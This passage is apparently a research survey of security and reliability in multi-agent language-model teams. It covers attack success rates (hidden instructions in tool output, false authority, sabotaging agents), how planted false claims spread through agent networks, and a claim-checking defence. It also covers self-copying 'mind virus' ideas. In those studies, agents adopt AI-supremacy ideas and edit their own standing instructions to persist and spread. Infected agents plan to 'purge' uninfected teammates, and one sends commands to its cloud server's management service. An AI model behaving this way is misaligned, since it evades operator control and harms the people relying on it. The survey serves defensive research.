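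| :- | :- | :- |
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 |

The figure for decentralised teams, whose members debate, is 7.8, less than twice the 4.4 for centralised teams. The figure of 17.2 is for independent teams, whose members never confer, so comparing it with 4.4 does not show the difference between decentralised and centralised teams.

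Trace-level amplification estimates the extra work, and task-level amplification is the ratio of failure rates. If one agent misreads a company's revenue and the team spends three rounds finding the mistake before delivering a correct report, the mistake increases trace-level amplification but leaves task-level amplification unchanged.

The two measures also have very different ranges. A single agent failed on 53% of the tasks, so no team could have failed more than 1.9 times as often. The average completion rates in the table imply a task-level amplification of 1.18 for the independent teams and almost exactly 1 for the other three.

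The order of the trace-level figures is probably more reliable than their size, because Kim and colleagues use one figure per arrangement for all six sets of tasks. The 17.2 is also hard to attribute to failed coordination, because independent agents do not coordinate, and the study counted no coordination failures among them. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features, such as efficiency, error amplification by itself did not significantly predict team performance.

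In the same study, agents left out information they needed in 24.1% of cases in independent teams, 11.2% in decentralised teams and 8.3% in centralised teams. The rates for contradictions were 16.8%, 11.5% and 9.1% respectively. An orchestrator can compare the workers' outputs before combining them, and debating peers can challenge each other, so both arrangements remove errors that independent teams pass on.

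More checking did not always help. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who does what, rose from 1.8% in centralised teams to 12.4% in hybrid ones, where agents communicate with both an orchestrator and their peers. Hybrid teams also made more numerical errors than single agents did.

The type of task mattered more than any of this. Centralised teams completed 81% more financial tasks than single agents, because separate agents could research filings, news and operations at the same time. In a planning game where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

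### How much a checking hub can help

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) gives a simple model of why a checking hub reduces errors. A job has n subtasks, and each worker gets its subtask wrong with probability p. If no agent checks the work, the job fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a hub catches and corrects a share d of the errors, each subtask stays wrong with probability p(1 − d), and the job fails with probability 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.

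Suppose a report has four sections, and each is wrong 5% of the time. Without checking, all four are right 81.5% of the time (0.95⁴), so the report contains an error 18.5% of the time. If a hub catches and corrects three in four errors, the error rate falls to 1.25% for each section and 4.9% for the whole report.

A catch rate of three in four is plausible for some models. In the experiment by McAllister and colleagues with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the saboteur spoiled 48 problems that the team would otherwise have solved, and adding a fixer reduced that number to 11. With the largest Qwen model, the number fell from 88 to one.

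The model assumes that workers err independently and that the hub makes no mistakes of its own. If the hub spoils one report in twenty, the failure rate rises from 4.9% to 9.7%. If it spoils more than about one in seven, the team does better without it. A hub running on the same language model as its workers may also miss the same errors they do.

A hub that makes failures from ordinary mistakes rare may still be inadequate against a saboteur, which is harder to contain. If one of the four workers always gets its section wrong, the unchecked report always fails. A hub that catches three-quarters of errors lowers the failure rate to 28%, but the rate is 52% if the saboteur hides its errors well enough that the hub catches only half of them.

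Banu considers the results of Kim and colleagues consistent with this model but warns against using 17.2 and 4.4 as estimates of its terms. Their independent teams had three agents, and under the model, a team of three can fail at most three times as often as one agent, well below 17.2.

### Six attacks on three kinds of team

Kim and colleagues studied honest mistakes, and the saboteurs in the programming teams only wrote bad code. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of attacks on teams of four specialists in law, finance, healthcare, education and news. It ran ten models in three arrangements: an orchestrator plans the work and assigns each step, the agents take turns in a fixed order, or each agent chooses who goes next.

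The table shows how often each attack succeeded, averaged over the ten models:

| Attack | Orchestrator | Fixed turns | Agents choose who is next |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Harmful instruction added to the user's request | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| Harmful request falsely attributed to someone in authority | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Harmful instruction hidden in a tool's output | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| One agent gives false, arbitrary or no results | 44% | 47% | 47% |
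| Two agents cooperate on a harmful task | 4% | 13% | 3% |
| Two agents contradict each other to derail the work | 10% | 23% | 14% |

The first two attacks usually worked under every arrangement. They are part of the user's request, which the whole team is supposed to carry out, so an orchestrator includes the harmful instruction in its plan and assigns it to a worker.

How the agents were arranged mattered most when the instruction was hidden in a tool's output, a form of prompt injection. One worker reads such an instruction partway through the job. An orchestrator that decides the next step from its own plan may continue without acting on it, whereas agents that take turns are more likely to act on what the previous agent passed along.

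Teams refused the hidden instructions in about 4% of trials, both with an orchestrator and with fixed turns. In the other trials, the attack either succeeded or failed without any agent objecting. Some of those failures may have been due to incompetence, since a team that gets little done will also carry out fewer hidden instructions. With the five models whose weights are public, teams with an orchestrator used only 34% of the tools they needed for harmless tasks, compared with 58% for teams with fixed turns.

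The results for the OpenAI and Google models are better evidence that an orchestrator helps. With those models, orchestrated teams did more of the harmless work than teams with fixed turns (58% against 41%) and still followed hidden instructions less often (16% against 38%).

With a single bad agent, the case closest to the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the three arrangements were within 4 points of each other. Kavathekar and colleagues relied partly on a language model to judge whether the attack had succeeded, and its verdicts did not always match human ones, so a gap of 3 or 4 points means little. They call the bad agent Byzantine, although it does not have to tell different neighbours different things.

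The low success rates for cooperating agents are somewhat misleading, because an attack counted as successful only if both agents completed their part. At least one of them used a harmful tool in about 22% of trials with an orchestrator and 34% with fixed turns. An agent that could only try to persuade the others never succeeded in any arrangement.

The orchestrator's advantage also depended on the software framework. When Kavathekar and colleagues ran seven of the models in a second one, CrewAI, the average safety score was 37 out of 100 with a central manager and 36 with agents working in sequence. They suggest the sequential teams did well because CrewAI assigns each task to an agent before work begins, which gives an attacker less chance to redirect the work partway through. They also describe the orchestrator as a single point of failure, but none of the six attacks targets it.

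## One false claim in star, chain and mesh networks

The experiments on language-model teams rarely corrupted the coordinator. But in *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false claim with either the coordinator or a worker, and counted the agents that accepted it. They also offer a formula for predicting whether such a claim will spread, and a defence that checks claims as they pass between agents.

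By the paper's definition, an agent adopts a claim if its output states or depends on it. For example, if the false claim is that a company's data has moved to a new address, a coding agent that downloads from that address has adopted the claim, even if it never mentions the move.

### How the spread model works

The model uses two numbers and a table. β (beta) is the chance that an agent adopts the claim in one round from one neighbour that holds it. δ (delta) is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in a round, for instance after checking the facts. The table, A, has a row and a column for every agent, with a 1 where the row's agent hears the column's agent and a 0 elsewhere.

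Suppose β is 0.1 and an agent hears three neighbours that all hold the claim. It resists each of them with probability 0.9 and all three with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%, so it adopts the claim with probability 27.1%. This assumes that the three attempts are independent. If sᵢ is the chance that agent i holds the claim, its value in the next round is:

(1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − (1 − βsⱼ)(1 − βsₖ)…]

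with one factor in the square brackets for each neighbour j, k and so on. The first term covers agents that hold the claim and keep it, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it.

While few agents hold the claim, a simpler rule is nearly as accurate. It sets each agent's new value to (1 − δ) times its old value, plus β times the sum of its neighbours' values. In the example, three neighbours then contribute 3β, or 30%, instead of 27.1%.

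The claim's growth rate now depends on that repeated summing. If every agent holds a number and replaces it each round with the sum of its neighbours' numbers, the spectral radius of A is the factor by which the numbers grow per round in the long run. In a full mesh of ten agents that all start at 1, each agent sums nine 1s, so the radius is 9. In a star of ten where the hub starts at 1 and the leaves at 0, each leaf has 1 and the hub has 0 after one round, and the hub has 9 after two. Ninefold growth in two rounds is an average of threefold per round, so the radius is 3.

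Because the first agent in a one-way chain receives no messages, its number becomes 0 after one round. The second agent's number becomes 0 a round later, and after ten rounds every number is 0, so the radius is 0.

The claim grows if (1 − δ) + β × radius is more than 1, which is the same as β × radius being more than δ. The condition comes from the study of epidemics, and *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) traces it to a 2003 paper on real networks. With β at 0.1 and δ at 0.5, ten agents give these results:

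| Network | Spectral radius | β × radius | Change per round | Prediction |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0 | × 0.5 | Dies out |
| Two-way chain | 1.9 | 0.19 | × 0.69 | Dies out |
| Star | 3 | 0.3 | × 0.8 | Dies out |
| Full mesh | 9 | 0.9 | × 1.4 | Grows |

Larger networks cross the threshold more easily. With the same β and δ, a mesh needs 7 agents to cross it, while a star needs 27.

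A claim that eventually dies out can still spread at first. If the hub of the ten-agent star starts with the claim, the expected number of holders rises from 1 to 1.4 in the first round before it falls. If a leaf starts with it, the expected number drops to 0.6 in the first round. In the mesh, the claim spreads but levels off when about 36% of the agents hold it, because agents then drop it as fast as others pick it up.

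### Planting the claim at the hub or at a leaf

Xie and colleagues tested six software frameworks for building agent teams. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the standing instructions of each team's first agent. Every agent eventually adopted the notice in MetaGPT (a chain), LangGraph and CrewAI (stars), and AutoGen and CAMEL (meshes). In the sixth framework, a chain built with LangChain, 89% of the agents did.

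The claim moved down the chains one agent at a time. In the stars it spread to the workers once the hub had adopted it, and in the meshes it reached everyone within three steps. Some teams included a reviewer, but that did not reliably stop it. However, the teams had only three or four members. An agent also has little reason to doubt its own standing instructions, so the test measures what happens once one member firmly holds a false claim, whereas an attacker would usually start earlier.

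In the two star frameworks, the starting point made a large difference:

| Framework | Planted at the hub | Planted at a leaf | Ratio |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| LangGraph | 100% of agents | 9.7% | 10.3 |
| CrewAI | 100% of agents | 15.9% | 6.3 |

This is the other side of the advantage that Huang and colleagues found for hierarchical teams, whose judge was always sound.

Xie and colleagues conclude that the supervisor in LangGraph acts as a barrier between the workers. The leaf figures suggest that the supervisor may not be the only reason the claim spread so little. One agent is 25% of a team of four, so an average of 9.7% means that in many runs even the worker that received the claim did not count as holding it.

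The spread model also predicts a much smaller gap. In the early rounds, a claim planted at the hub of a four-agent star should lead to about 1.7 times as much adoption as one planted at a leaf. If agents never drop the claim, it should eventually reach everyone from either position. The model uses the same β for every link, but workers probably accept a manager's instructions far more readily than a manager accepts a worker's report, which would explain a wider gap.

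Hubs vary widely in how readily they accept a leaf's claim. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026) gave a leader an adviser that argued for a wrong formula for the pressure loss in a pipe. A leader running on GPT-4o mini accepted the wrong answer in every trial without a warning about misleading advice, and in 43% of trials with one. Leaders running on the stronger GPT-4o and o3-mini never accepted it, though GPT-4o got the right answer in only 62% of trials.

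Speaking order also mattered. With one honest and one misleading adviser, the GPT-4o mini leader was misled in 30% of trials when the honest adviser spoke second and in none when the honest adviser spoke first. The spread model does not capture this effect because it treats all messages in a round alike.

### The same claim in different wording

In a second set of tests, Xie and colleagues planted the claim in an ordinary message, as an outside attacker might, and checked whether it reached the team's final result. Stated plainly, it rarely did. The main exception was MetaGPT on mathematics problems, at 47%. Presenting the claim as an official instruction or an urgent security matter changed the results completely. These are averages over three kinds of task, with 60 runs of each:

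| Framework | Arrangement | Official instruction | Security matter |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| LangChain | Chain | 92% | 100% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 99% | 89% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 98% | 99% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 100% | 99% |
| LangGraph | Star | 100% | 99% |
| CrewAI | Star | 43% | 41% |

The two stars differ by 57 or 58 points, while the LangGraph star is within 10 points of every chain and mesh. Both stars have four agents and a central coordinator, so a diagram of who talks to whom would not distinguish them. Xie and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the frameworks' rules for routing and coordinating work, but did not test which rule was responsible.

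In the model, a claim's wording affects its spread only through β and δ. If a more official tone raises β from 0.1 to 0.2 in the earlier example, the star's β × radius rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and crosses the threshold with no new links.

### Correcting a claim late

A false claim is harder to remove once other work depends on it. If an architect has designed a program around the wrong data source and an engineer has written the code, correcting the original notice doesn't fix the design or the code. Xie and colleagues intervened at step 2, 4 or 6 of a workflow, by which time the team had produced an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of work containing the error, respectively.

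They call this "consensus inertia", a growing resistance to correction. But the figures count the bad work that existed before the correction, so they would rise with time even if the agents accepted every correction immediately.

The spread model gives a reason to expect resistance to correction. In the ten-agent mesh with β at 0.1, a corrected agent has a 10% chance of adopting the claim again in the next round if one neighbour holds it, and a 61% chance if all nine do. A late correction therefore has to reach many agents at about the same time.

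Other work has reached similar conclusions. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), language-model agents that had agreed on a claim kept agreeing after the pressure to accept it ended. An implausible claim took more pressure to establish, but the agents then held it just as firmly. *How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (Itkin, 2026) models a few strong agents pulling a group of weak ones towards the truth. In sparse networks, the strong agents need more influence to reverse an established falsehood than to prevent it.

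### Why a chain with radius 0 still passes the claim on

To fit β and δ, Xie and colleagues ran networks of five agents for five rounds, 20 times each. They planted a random codeword in place of a false claim and counted the agents that repeated it exactly:

| Network | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Spectral radius | β × radius | Agents reached |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
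| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |
| Full mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |

Each agent in the chain passed messages only to the next, so the chain's spectral radius is 0. The threshold therefore predicts that the codeword will die out, but it reached 92% of the agents.

The prediction is about the long run, but the result comes from a job that lasts only five rounds. A radius of 0 means the codeword cannot circulate forever, because no loop brings it back to an agent that has dropped it. With δ at 0.005, however, an agent keeps the codeword for 200 rounds on average, far longer than the job. Even if each agent had only one chance to pass it on, a β of 0.92 would give an average reach of 85%. For a team that finishes its work in a few steps, the chance that a claim passes each link matters more than whether it could persist indefinitely.

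Adding some backward links to the chain cannot lower the radius, yet the false claim reached fewer agents, 82%, in the chain with these links. With 20 trials per network, that gap may be partly due to chance.

Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, found the same mismatch with ordinary errors. Their agents updated a set of values over 12 steps. A measure derived from the spectral radius ranked the chain as the most stable, but the chain's errors added up to 2,094, against 1,241 for the mesh and 1,184 for the star. Each agent in the chain added a small error and passed the result on, while the other two arrangements combined four answers at every step. If the four errors are independent, averaging them halves the typical error.

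The star did worst on a different test, in which Parks and Alharthi altered a number in the input. Its final answer moved by 444 on average, compared with 247 for the mesh and 238 for the chain. Combining several answers protects against errors that the agents make separately, but much less against a wrong number that all of them receive.

The codeword tests are weak evidence of whether the threshold works for networks with loops. A random codeword gives agents nothing to disprove, so they have no reason to drop it. Xie and colleagues also stopped counting once every agent had the codeword and assumed they all kept it for the remaining rounds, so the data can't show any later recovery. Both choices push δ towards 0, where almost any network with a loop is above the threshold. None of the fitted networks resembles the worked example, where agents drop a claim half the time.

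The fitted curves closely match the observed averages, but the model starts every agent at the average adoption rate of the first round. In the modelled chain, the last agent may therefore hold the codeword before it could have arrived, while the first agent, which received it directly, may not. A close match to the average does not confirm that the model correctly reproduces the codeword's route. Xie and colleagues describe the threshold as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

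### More links or stronger links

The fitted value of β is 0.92 in the chain, 0.67 in the star and 0.37 in the mesh, but it should be the same in every network if it described only how readily a model accepts false claims. The starting assumption may distort these figures. It is also plausible that an agent that reads four messages gives each of them less weight than an agent that has to rely on a single source.

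This could offset much of the danger of a dense network. The mesh has twice the star's radius, but its β × radius is only about 10% higher (1.48 versus 1.34).

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) works out the extreme case, in which each sender divides a fixed amount of influence among its listeners. Suppose that amount is 0.9 for each of the ten agents in the earlier example. In the mesh, every link still gets 0.1. In the star, the hub gives each leaf 0.1, but each leaf gives the hub its full 0.9. The claim in the star therefore grows by a factor of 9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.81 over two rounds, or 0.9 per round. This matches the mesh, so the star is now above the threshold too.

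Niu and colleagues prove that this holds for any network in which every agent has at least one listener and all agents are equally susceptible. In such networks, adding links does not affect whether a new claim starts to grow, but it can affect how far it spreads.

They also ran six agents on the model grok-4.3, with influence per link held constant. A false claim convinced an average of 0.67 immediate neighbours when each agent had two, 1.33 when each had four and 1.67 when each had five, which is one third of the neighbours in each case. The experimenters had effectively set this fraction, because they told each agent how reliable the false report and its own source were, and the agents followed those ratings in all 420 decisions. The experiment therefore shows that more links expose more agents, but not how easily grok-4.3 accepts false claims from other agents.

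Removing links can also make agents less accurate. Niu and colleagues consider 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time, independently of one another. An agent must hear from 16 others for the majority answer among them, counting its own, to be right 90% of the time. If a false claim passes along each link an average of 0.04 times before its sender is corrected, each agent can have up to 24 links before the claim starts to spread to more and more agents. If the average is 0.08, even 16 links are too many, so no network can both reach 90% accuracy and contain the claim. Agents that tend to make the same mistakes would need more than 16 links to reach that accuracy, and might not reach it at all.

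### Checking claims before they become shared context

The defence that Xie and colleagues propose leaves the links alone and works on the messages. A program sits between the agents and keeps a record of claims, showing where each one came from and which others it supports or contradicts. For every message, it does the following:

1. It splits the message into single claims.
2. It compares each claim with those already confirmed in the record. A claim that follows from them passes.
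3. If a claim contradicts them, the program holds the message and returns it to the sender with the evidence, asking for a rewrite. After a set number of failed attempts, it removes the claim.
4. If the record settles nothing either way, the next step depends on the mode. The fast mode labels the claim as uncertain and passes it on. The balanced mode looks up such claims only when they come from influential agents, such as a hub. The strict mode looks up all of them.

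If a claim stays uncertain, agents can pass it on with a label, but it never enters the confirmed part of the record. In the model, the checks lower β and the corrections raise δ.

The tests used one chain, one mesh and one star. Tokens here are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes:

| Defence | Result free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
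| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Agents reread their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Claim record, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim record, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim record, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| CFG | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

The baseline for the headline improvement, from 32% to at least 89% with the record, is agents that reread their own messages, not undefended teams. These averages also include plainly stated claims, which mostly fail anyway. For the two disguised versions alone, rereading kept the claim out of 6% of results, and the record kept it out of 86%, 90% and 93% in its three modes.

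AGrail replaces whole messages that it classifies as unsafe, and CFG checks whether work moves between agents in a permitted order. Both kept the false claim out of about three quarters of the results, but usually left the team without a usable result. Removing only the false claim does less damage to the work than removing the whole message.

The fast mode provided most of the benefit. It doesn't look anything up, so its protection must come from the labels and from contradictions with claims already in the record. Strict checking added another five percentage points but nearly tripled token use. In LangGraph, the star network, strict checking did not help against the claim presented as a security matter, which stayed out of 77% of results in every mode.

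Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the strict version to see which mattered. It kept 40% of results clean without splitting messages into claims, and 14% without the checks. When it made the checks but could not block or return anything, the figure was 3%, about the same as the 2% with no defence, so detecting false claims without stopping them gave almost no protection.

That also limits what a record of origins can do on its own. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed claims with no known support down a chain of five agents. When the claims were passed as plain text, 63% still had their original meaning at the end if all five agents ran on the same model, and 31% did if they ran on five different ones. Attaching each claim's source, history and lack of support raised the same-model figure to 97%. The labels stopped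 agents from embellishing the claims, but nothing checked or blocked the claims themselves, so more unsupported claims reached the end of the chain with their meaning intact.

### Who has to be trusted

The record centralises monitoring even in a team whose agents otherwise work as equals. Its operator can read every message and hold back any claim. The team also depends on the language model that judges uncertain claims and on the knowledge base that model uses. In the tests, the attacker could not tamper with any of these.

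A false claim in the confirmed part of the record would be worse than one held by an ordinary hub, because the program would let through claims that follow from it and send back true claims that contradict it. An attacker who took over the program could cause this, and so could an honest mistake. In a test against human labels, the small model that compares claims with the record wrongly accepted only 2.3% of unsupported claims. But it accepted few claims overall, and one in five of those it accepted was unsupported.

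The program also reads only messages, so it misses a claim that an agent saved in its persistent memory. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents rely on, finds that memory systems often give little help in telling where a stored item came from or whether it is still valid.

An operator who does not want to let one program block messages can run it as an auditor on saved logs instead. The auditor can trace where a claim entered and which agents passed it on. Its mistakes cannot interrupt the work, but by the time it runs, the team has already delivered its result.

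## Self-copying ideas among language-model agents

In the star, chain and mesh tests, false claims spread with the plans and code that agents passed on. The "mind viruses" that Papadopoulos and colleagues study also make an infected agent contact others about the idea, including agents it had no other reason to contact.

Suppose one of 40 agents misreads an exchange rate and sends it to three colleagues, who use it in their reports. The error stops at those three reports unless other agents build on them. Now suppose the agent instead persuades three colleagues to adopt a rule and to persuade three more agents each. If everyone complies and no agent is contacted twice, the rule reaches 3 agents after one round, 12 after two and 39 after three. The first agent converted only three of the 39 itself, so isolating it after the third round achieves almost nothing.

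If the agents have saved the idea in persistent memory, an operator would have to reset most of them and their files at once, because any agent that still had the idea could spread it to the others again.

In some earlier demonstrations, software copied text automatically. For example, an email assistant might store incoming text and retrieve it when writing to someone else. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied agents that receive an idea in an ordinary message and have to be persuaded by it. The idea keeps spreading only if each agent accepts it, saves it and later raises it with another agent.

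### One persuader in a coding team

The first experiment used the six coding agents described at the start, one of which held the idea from the beginning and could only send messages. In the first network, it could message all five others. In the second, it could message only one intermediary, which could message the remaining four.

Two of the ideas, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were mostly harmless. The harmful ones were that AI systems should dominate people and that one country (China, America or Germany, depending on the version) should dominate the world. An automated search varied the first agent's instructions over several generations and kept the versions that spread best.

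At the end of a run, each agent learned that its conversation was about to be wiped and had one last turn to write in its memory file. A language model then scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. When the idea was whale welfare, a file scored 1 for retelling a story about whales and 3 if it showed that the agent had adopted the cause, for instance by proposing conservation measures that nobody had suggested to it.

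These are the results for one harmful and one harmless idea when the first agent could reach everyone:

| Model | AI supremacy | AI welfare |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spread | Spread |
| Qwen 3.5 32B | Spread | Spread |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Spread | Agents did not write to their memory files |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Did not spread | Spread |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Did not spread | Spread |
| GPT-5.4 | Did not spread | Spread |

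The DeepSeek result probably reflects a limit of the measure, which counts an agent as uninfected if it adopts an idea without writing it down. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the model's weak abilities.

Even a harmless idea can keep agents from doing the operator's work. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that had taken up the cause of whales wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact researchers, although they had no means of doing so. Harmful ideas led to worse behaviour, though the most serious behaviour was rare. Gemini 3 Flash agents that had adopted AI supremacy often altered files so that the idea would persist. In one of 20 trials, an agent sent commands to the management service of the cloud server it was running on.

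Infected agents, including some that had started out clean, often discussed converting or "purging" members that had not adopted the idea. In one exchange, an agent declared a teammate hostile and urged another to help lock down the code against it. This is the false accusation problem from the energy community, except that the accusers may now be a majority. If they are, a team that isolates suspects by vote would isolate its uninfected members.

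Spread dropped sharply when the first agent could reach only an intermediary. The extra step alone would cause some drop. If an agent adopted the idea 60% of the time on hearing it, and the intermediary were as persuasive as the first agent, each of the four agents behind the intermediary would adopt the idea 36% of the time. But the intermediary was probably less persuasive, because it had coding tasks to finish while the first agent only had to send messages. The search had also selected instructions that worked when the first agent could reach everyone, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found that these did not carry over well.

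The result gives operators a reason to keep agents that read outside text at the edge of the network, connected to the rest through a single intermediary. It is weaker evidence that this would work against an attacker who knows about the intermediary and prepares for it.

### A chain of brief meetings

In the coding team, the first agent could keep writing to the others throughout the run, and it did much of the converting itself. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a chain of meetings to test whether an idea could keep spreading without its first carrier. Two agents, each in its own isolated workspace, can exchange messages over ten turns each. The software then wipes the conversation, and an agent that has picked up the idea goes on to meet a new agent. Each time the idea passes from one agent to the next counts as a hop.

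An agent keeps only its files between meetings. These include a memory file, which the agent has to open, and a file of standing instructions, which the software inserts into the agent's system prompt at every startup. The agent can edit both. The standing instructions were normally the default text from OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents.

Each infected agent might infect several more, so following them all would soon require too many meetings. The experiment therefore used a fixed number of meetings at each hop, divided among the agents infected at the previous hop. The infection rate, p, was the share of meetings that caused a new infection.

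If an infected agent meets k agents that have not yet adopted the idea, and converts each with probability p, it converts k × p of them on average. The number of infected agents grows when k × p is more than 1, so each must meet more than 1/p agents that have not adopted the idea. This is the same kind of condition as the spectral threshold for false claims, but counted per infected agent instead of per round.

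Papadopoulos and colleagues illustrate the chain with a diagram in which one meeting in six succeeds, a rate of about 16%. At p = 0.16, 1/p is 6.25, so each infected agent would have to meet at least seven others for the idea to keep spreading. Seven meetings produce 1.12 new infections on average, so the number of new infections per hop roughly triples over ten hops. Six meetings produce an average of 0.96, and the idea slowly dies out.

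Even above the threshold, an idea that starts with one agent can die out by chance. If the agent has seven meetings, each with a 16% chance of passing the idea on, all seven fail about 30% of the time. Including failures at later hops, the idea would die out about three times in four. An operator who has seen several outbreaks die out therefore can't conclude that the next one will.

The rule also assumes that p stays the same from hop to hop and that infected agents meet only uninfected ones. Once half the agents in a group have the idea, an infected agent needs about twice as many meetings to convert the same number of others.

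The measured rates were much higher than 16%. In one set of tests, the idea was an instruction to do something specific, ranging from leaving an advertisement in a text file to deleting a user's files. All four instructions spread among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. After a small fall at the second hop, the rate remained mostly constant. It depended heavily on where the agent had saved the instruction:

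| Agent passing it on | Share of later carriers | Converted the next agent | Failed to pass it on | Next agent did not take it up |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| First agent | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Saved it in its standing instructions | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Saved it in another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

An agent that saved the instruction in its standing instructions would need to meet only two others for the idea to grow, compared with six for an agent that saved it elsewhere. Agents that saved it elsewhere usually failed to pass it on because they missed or dismissed the file when they woke up, and so never tried. When they did try, they succeeded about 55% of the time, not far below the 71% for agents with edited standing instructions.

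Preventing agents from editing their standing instructions should therefore slow the spread considerably. It might help less than the table suggests, because the search used agents that could edit those instructions. A search using agents that couldn't edit them might find better ways to use the other files.

### How the content changes

An idea can keep spreading after it has lost its original meaning. For the ideologies, Papadopoulos and colleagues checked over ten hops whether an agent's files contained something it was likely to pass on, and whether the agent expressed the original ideology when answering indirect questions. One of these questions was a request for help shutting down outdated AI agents.

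The versions from the coding team did poorly in the chain. Of the six ideologies, counting the three countries separately, two failed to convert even the first agent and one had trouble spreading beyond a few hops. The other three lasted all ten hops, but the agents' answers showed little of the ideology.

A new search using the chain itself produced some versions that kept most of their content for ten hops. Others kept infecting agents at about the same rate while their ideology faded. An argument for AI rights lost its position on rights and became a custom of agents acknowledging one another. An argument for American dominance became a remark about depending on the Linux computers the agents ran on.

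The content changed partly because agents combined the idea with their default instructions to be helpful. The agents also reworded it, usually into a form that the next agent would be more likely to accept. Versions that included an instruction to copy them exactly changed less.

An operator who searches only for the original idea may therefore think an outbreak is over while a reworded version is still spreading. The reworded version can also be more contagious. In a longer, 20-hop test, Papadopoulos and colleagues deleted everything between meetings except the standing instructions, so that they could compare the surviving texts. By the end, two of the four action instructions had accumulated changes, and some of the changed versions infected more agents than the originals. The chain favours persuasive wording because only versions that persuade an agent reach the next hop.

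*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found the opposite kind of loss in more recent models, where agents kept the goal but lost the means of passing it on. Its assistants never message each other, and the idea moves in files that their users exchange. Each infected assistant sent its new files through a service controlled by the attacker, which restored the original wording. The service prevented most of the drift, so these rates are not comparable with those from the chain of meetings. They are averages over 36 simulated workflows with 3 to 12 assistants, each starting with one infected file:

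| Model | Assistants that kept the goal | Kept enough to pass it on too | Runs reaching a second hop | Runs reaching a fourth hop |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 93% | 76% |

With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 27% of the assistants had the goal in memory but had reworded the rest so much that they were unlikely to infect other agents. They could still act on the goal, so counting only contagious agents would understate the harm.

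Files also make resets less effective, because clearing an assistant's memory does little if the assistant then reads the same infected file again. In a larger simulation of 30 assistants, one file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps, and 22 of the 30 infections in that run traced back to it.

### Which agents resisted

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in the chain even when the experimenters placed the idea in its standing instructions. It removed the text and warned the agent it met. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its standing instructions were blank. But GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action instructions as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, despite having resisted the idea of AI supremacy in the coding team. Newer and more capable models were generally more resistant, but an operator can't infer a model's resistance from its general ability or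 from its response to one kind of idea.

The agent's situation mattered too. In further tests, Papadopoulos and colleagues changed one thing at a time:

- Agents with blank standing instructions were easier to infect than agents with the default ones.
- Agents with coding tasks spread the idea less, mostly because infected agents got absorbed in the work and forgot to mention it.
- Agents that believed they were talking on a social network were more suspicious, and infection rates fell substantially.

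Agents with a blank identity were more susceptible than agents with an existing one, but an existing identity was not reliable protection. An agent told to behave as a pirate accepted the action instruction and agreed, in character, to pass it on. Keeping agents busy with other tasks is also unreliable, since the protection ends when the tasks run out.

Filtering by style would also be unreliable. Many of the ideas the search produced focused on consciousness, memory and "resonance", whatever their subject. These themes came largely from the language model that wrote the ideas, since they appeared about as often in its first drafts as in the successful versions. Without the themes, harmful ideologies spread less well on average, but some versions still spread.

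### A warning that works like a vaccine

The most effective defence was a short paragraph added to an agent's standing instructions. It warned that some other agents carried self-copying ideas, and that a request to do something and pass the request on to the next agent was a sign of one. This completely stopped the action instructions from spreading. In many cases, the warned agent also persuaded the agent carrying the idea to delete it.

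Papadopoulos and colleagues then repeated their search, this time against Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that had the warning. The model proposing new versions could read the failed conversations and had information about what it needed to get around. After 15 generations and more than 150 versions, none had spread beyond one hop. In a few cases, an agent carried out the requested action but refused to pass it on, so the warning stopped the spread but did not always protect the agent.

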